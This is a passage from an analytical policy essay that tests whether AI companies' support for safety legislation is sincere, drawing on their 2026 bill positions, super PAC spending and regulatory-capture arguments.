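A conditional cooperator can also fail one of these tests for an honest reason, such as a badly drafted bill. Congress could avoid this problem by offering a company exactly what it says it wants, such as a law whose strict duties take effect only when China adopts equivalent ones. The Montreal Protocol had a similar condition, taking effect only once enough large consumers of CFCs had ratified it. A company that opposes any rule might still support such a law if it expected China to refuse, so its response would be most informative when Chinese agreement looked likely.

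### Changing one thing at a time

Bills usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to know why a company supports one and opposes another. The reason is easier to identify when two bills differ mainly in one respect.

The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, kept the main duties in state AI laws and widened their coverage. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it also kept the states' $500 million revenue threshold and would have required outside audits every six months. A developer that opposed California's law only because companies elsewhere in America might escape it had no reason to oppose these duties. But if the developer was worried about Chinese rivals, it had little reason to drop its opposition, because the draft would have bound few companies that the state laws didn't already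 cover.

OpenAI's own requests allow a similar comparison. In March 2025 it asked for voluntary cooperation and relief from state law, rather than asking Congress to put safety duties on every American developer. By 2026 it wanted Congress to adopt the duties that the three states had in common. The first request suggests that OpenAI disliked the duties themselves, while the second suggests that it would accept them if its American rivals had to as well. But it backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits without backing the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

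In Illinois, OpenAI first supported SB 3444, which had a liability shield, and then dropped it for SB 315, which has audits and no shield. The duty became heavier, but the coverage stayed the same. The bills did not differ in their power to bind a company in China, so unbound rivals cannot explain the switch. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI's employees had objected to its support for the first bill. OpenAI's acceptance of a heavier duty that binds only some developers counts in its favour, but a company opposed to any rule might have done the same under pressure from its own staff.

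Anthropic faced a comparable choice in Congress and picked the lighter duty. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic's lobbyists were showing legislators their own draft bill. Under it, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal body could suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model directly. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who criticised the June draft, called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

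Competition from Chinese companies can't explain why Anthropic prefers one bill to the other, since both would leave mostly the same companies unbound. Distrust of the administration might explain it. Washington had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models that June, which gave the company an honest reason to want a judge involved.

The draft's treatment of the states is harder to defend. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The day before Politico's report, Anthropic had asked California to create independent assessors, which the federal draft would probably have blocked. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that states should mostly be free to go further than Congress. Anthropic had said in June that states should keep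 full authority "absent a strong federal law", so the positions are compatible only if its draft counts as a strong law.

Bullock doubts that it does. In posts quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and that it contained none of the sensible proposals in Amodei's November essay. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong federal and state safety laws. That prediction overlooks Anthropic's support for SB 53 and for the audits in SB 315. But he also proposed a good test, in which someone writes the bill Amodei described and publicly asks Anthropic whether it supports the bill. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities. Trahan's rewritten bill could serve as a first test, because it would let states keep stricter laws, as Amodei wants.

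### Who paid for what in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs dominated the AI industry's spending on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly candidates from both parties and oppose policies that "stifle innovation". Public First formed within months to counter it. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, also formed to oppose Leading the Future but had far less money.

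| | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards, no federal preemption | Candidates who favour regulating AI |
| Money raised | Nearly $76 million by June 2026, main super PAC only | $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic | About $742,000 by June 2026 |
| Money spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count | More than $2 million, in two races |
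| Results | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 candidates won | Both candidates it opposed lost |

The spending totals and results for the two large networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The Center for Political Accountability (2026) gives the June receipts, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives Public First's fundraising, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives Guardrails Alliance's spending. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker with a different total, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. State contests may explain part of the difference, since Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida.

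Leading the Future's win rate doesn't show how much influence it had, because it mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found days before the election that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. It also reported that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

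OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025 and the same amount to a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Gizmodo. They had pledged another $25 million for 2026. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* reports that Brockman withdrew that pledge in September, writing to colleagues that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here". The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Their firm has invested in OpenAI.

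OpenAI says these donations were not its own. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), it wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had any view into its operations. Lehane had earlier explained that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, 2026).

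Transformer disputes how separate the two are. Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. Nathan Leamer, who runs its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders and that corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI denied that any OpenAI money had gone to the group or its affiliates. Leamer may have meant Brockman, but public filings can't confirm this, because Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors. The fairest reading for now is that the $25 million shows what OpenAI's president was willing to fund. But he is hardly an outsider, since he signed the White House accord for the company and proposed capability limits alongside Altman in November.

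### Whether the money went towards binding anyone

Leading the Future says it wants "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework", and some of the candidates it has supported fit that aim. It supported Obernolte, a lead sponsor of the Great American AI Act, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Ben McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries in Utah, wants federal guardrails.

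Other choices by Leading the Future fit less well with conditional support. Reuters reports that the group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and that it funded two Republicans who campaign against "heavy-handed" regulation. In 2025 it and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. It then spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. But around the same time, Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act.

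A group that wanted a rule to bind every American developer would not normally try to defeat a legislator for writing a light version of that rule. Transformer suggests that the group is trying to satisfy two sets of backers, since OpenAI has moved towards regulation while Andreessen Horowitz has not. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both the RAISE Act and SB 315. In a 2025 post, Brockman wrote in his defence that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". He could have made that easier to believe by funding candidates who had promised to vote for a federal safety law.

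The company's staff spent differently. Donors who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, according to a Transformer analysis cited by the Center for Political Accountability. Wiener and Rutinel both won seats in the House.

Anthropic gave $20 million of company money in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of Public First. Anthropic barred the group from using the first gift to influence federal elections, but neither organization disclosed this until a reporter asked, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Many news reports treated that gift as campaign money. The second gift has a similar restriction that also covers state and local races. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy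 funding to $40 million* reports that Amodei personally gave the super PAC $1 million and that Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in a single quarter.

The restriction matters less than it appears to. Public First Action may run adverts that praise a member of Congress for supporting AI safeguards, as long as they do not tell people how to vote. Anthropic's money can also pay for policy work that other donors would otherwise have funded, which leaves those donors more to spend on elections. Public First says it spent over $63 million on the midterms, but only about $40 million of the $80 million it had reportedly raised came from donors other than Anthropic. Either other donors gave at least another $23 million, or the $63 million includes advertising that does not legally count as election spending.

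Anthropic's spending helped a movement for stricter American rules, so the company does better on this test than a company that only writes essays. But Reuters says Public First Action opposes federal preemption, while Anthropic's lobbyists were promoting a bill that would preempt some state laws.

### Where each developer stands

In the table below, a chief executive's policy proposals count as company acts. Personal donations and endorsements are in the last row. A dash means the question has not been assessed, so it is not evidence that the company did nothing.

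| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does its objection change with coverage? | In 2025 it sought no national duties; it now wants the state duties nationwide | Supports similar duties in state and federal law | Google's 2025 request for a national framework could have meant strict duties or none | Opposed SB 1047 and the EU code mainly over their contents | Objected to the EU code's contents |
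| Does it back a wide rule once a bill exists? | Backs the FRONTIER Act's audits, not the whole bill | Wrote a weaker bill | — | — | — |
| Does it spend on getting rivals bound? | Lobbies for federal duties; says it funds no super PACs | $40 million for policy work; lobbies for its own bill | Google's lobbyists sought a moratorium on state laws | Its lobbyists sought the moratorium too | — |
| Does it accept cheap partial duties? | Yes: SB 315, EU code | Yes: SB 53, SB 315, EU code | Google signed the EU code, with reservations | Refused the EU code | Signed only the EU code's safety chapter |
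| Does it propose ways to bind rivals? | Access to models in return for compliance; common capability limits | Chip controls; a coalition that others can join | Reviews that could become a condition of selling in America | — | — |
| What have executives, staff or investors done for themselves? | The Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz's side gave $75 million to Leading the Future | Amodei and employees gave to Public First | — | Its chief scientist signed the employees' statement | Musk backed SB 1047 and praised rivals' plans |

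OpenAI and Anthropic do best at accepting undemanding duties and publishing proposals, which a company opposed to any rule could most easily do to feign support. Their answers on a strict national bill are mixed. Their 2026 delays are more convincing, since a company that cared only about profit probably wouldn't postpone its next model by six weeks unless an incident or a law forced it to.

Meta has mostly objected to what rules require rather than to which companies they cover, so there is little reason to think it would support a rule just because it bound everyone. Musk's endorsements go further than xAI's own conduct. NDTV Profit puts his spending on the 2026 elections at more than $445 million, but we can't tell from that total what he wanted from AI law.

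### When a strict rule is good for business

Legislators can make the opposite mistake and treat a developer's support for strict rules as proof that it cares about safety. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its competitors' costs more. Suppose a safety law costs a large developer $2 for each unit it sells and costs its smaller competitors $5, and the market price rises by $3. If sales hold steady, the large developer earns $1 more per unit and its competitors earn $2 less.

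Fixed costs can burden small companies more than large ones. If safety testing costs $25 million a year, as Astral Codex Ten guessed, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 5% for one that earns $500 million. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it.

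*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, explains how sincere and selfish people can support the same rule. Baptists wanted the law to close liquor stores on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers gained from the law because it left them with no legal competition on Sundays. The bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists insincere, and one company can have both motives.

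OpenAI and Anthropic answer the charge by proposing to exempt small companies. OpenAI's Lehane wanted the law to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's framework would exempt any company with yearly AI revenue below $500 million and yearly AI research spending below $1 billion.

That is a good answer to the claim that these companies want to crush small start-ups, but it worsens the problem of unbound rivals. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also wants a threshold based on capability. Such a threshold would bind a small company with a powerful model, but that company would have good reason to complain about the cost. No threshold can fully satisfy both the concern about small start-ups and the concern about unbound rivals.

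A more plausible suspicion is that a developer wants to burden competitors of its own size. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei wants the government to require testing and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic. Karpf thinks Amodei's worry is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. The mandatory waiting period that Amodei proposed in November partly answers this suspicion, because it would make Anthropic wait several times longer than it does now.

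Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is stronger. He expects evaluators to apply for jobs at Anthropic if they have the same skills as its employees but earn a fifth as much. Anthropic's federal draft would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. The company's proposal to California would have paid them from a state-managed fund, which deals with the conflict of interest better.

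Rules that are too weak can also serve large developers. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that Amodei's plan could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Stan (2026) argued in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's apparently contradictory positions on state and federal law make sense if it wants to control who writes the rules. Backing a bill that someone else wrote is therefore better evidence of a company's conditional support than backing its own draft.

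Legislators can check whether a company supports a bill because it would burden smaller rivals. They could offer a version with the same duties but a higher threshold, so that only the largest developers had to comply. A company with that motive would lose interest, but one that wanted safer AI should still support the bill, unless it could show that the exempted companies were dangerous.
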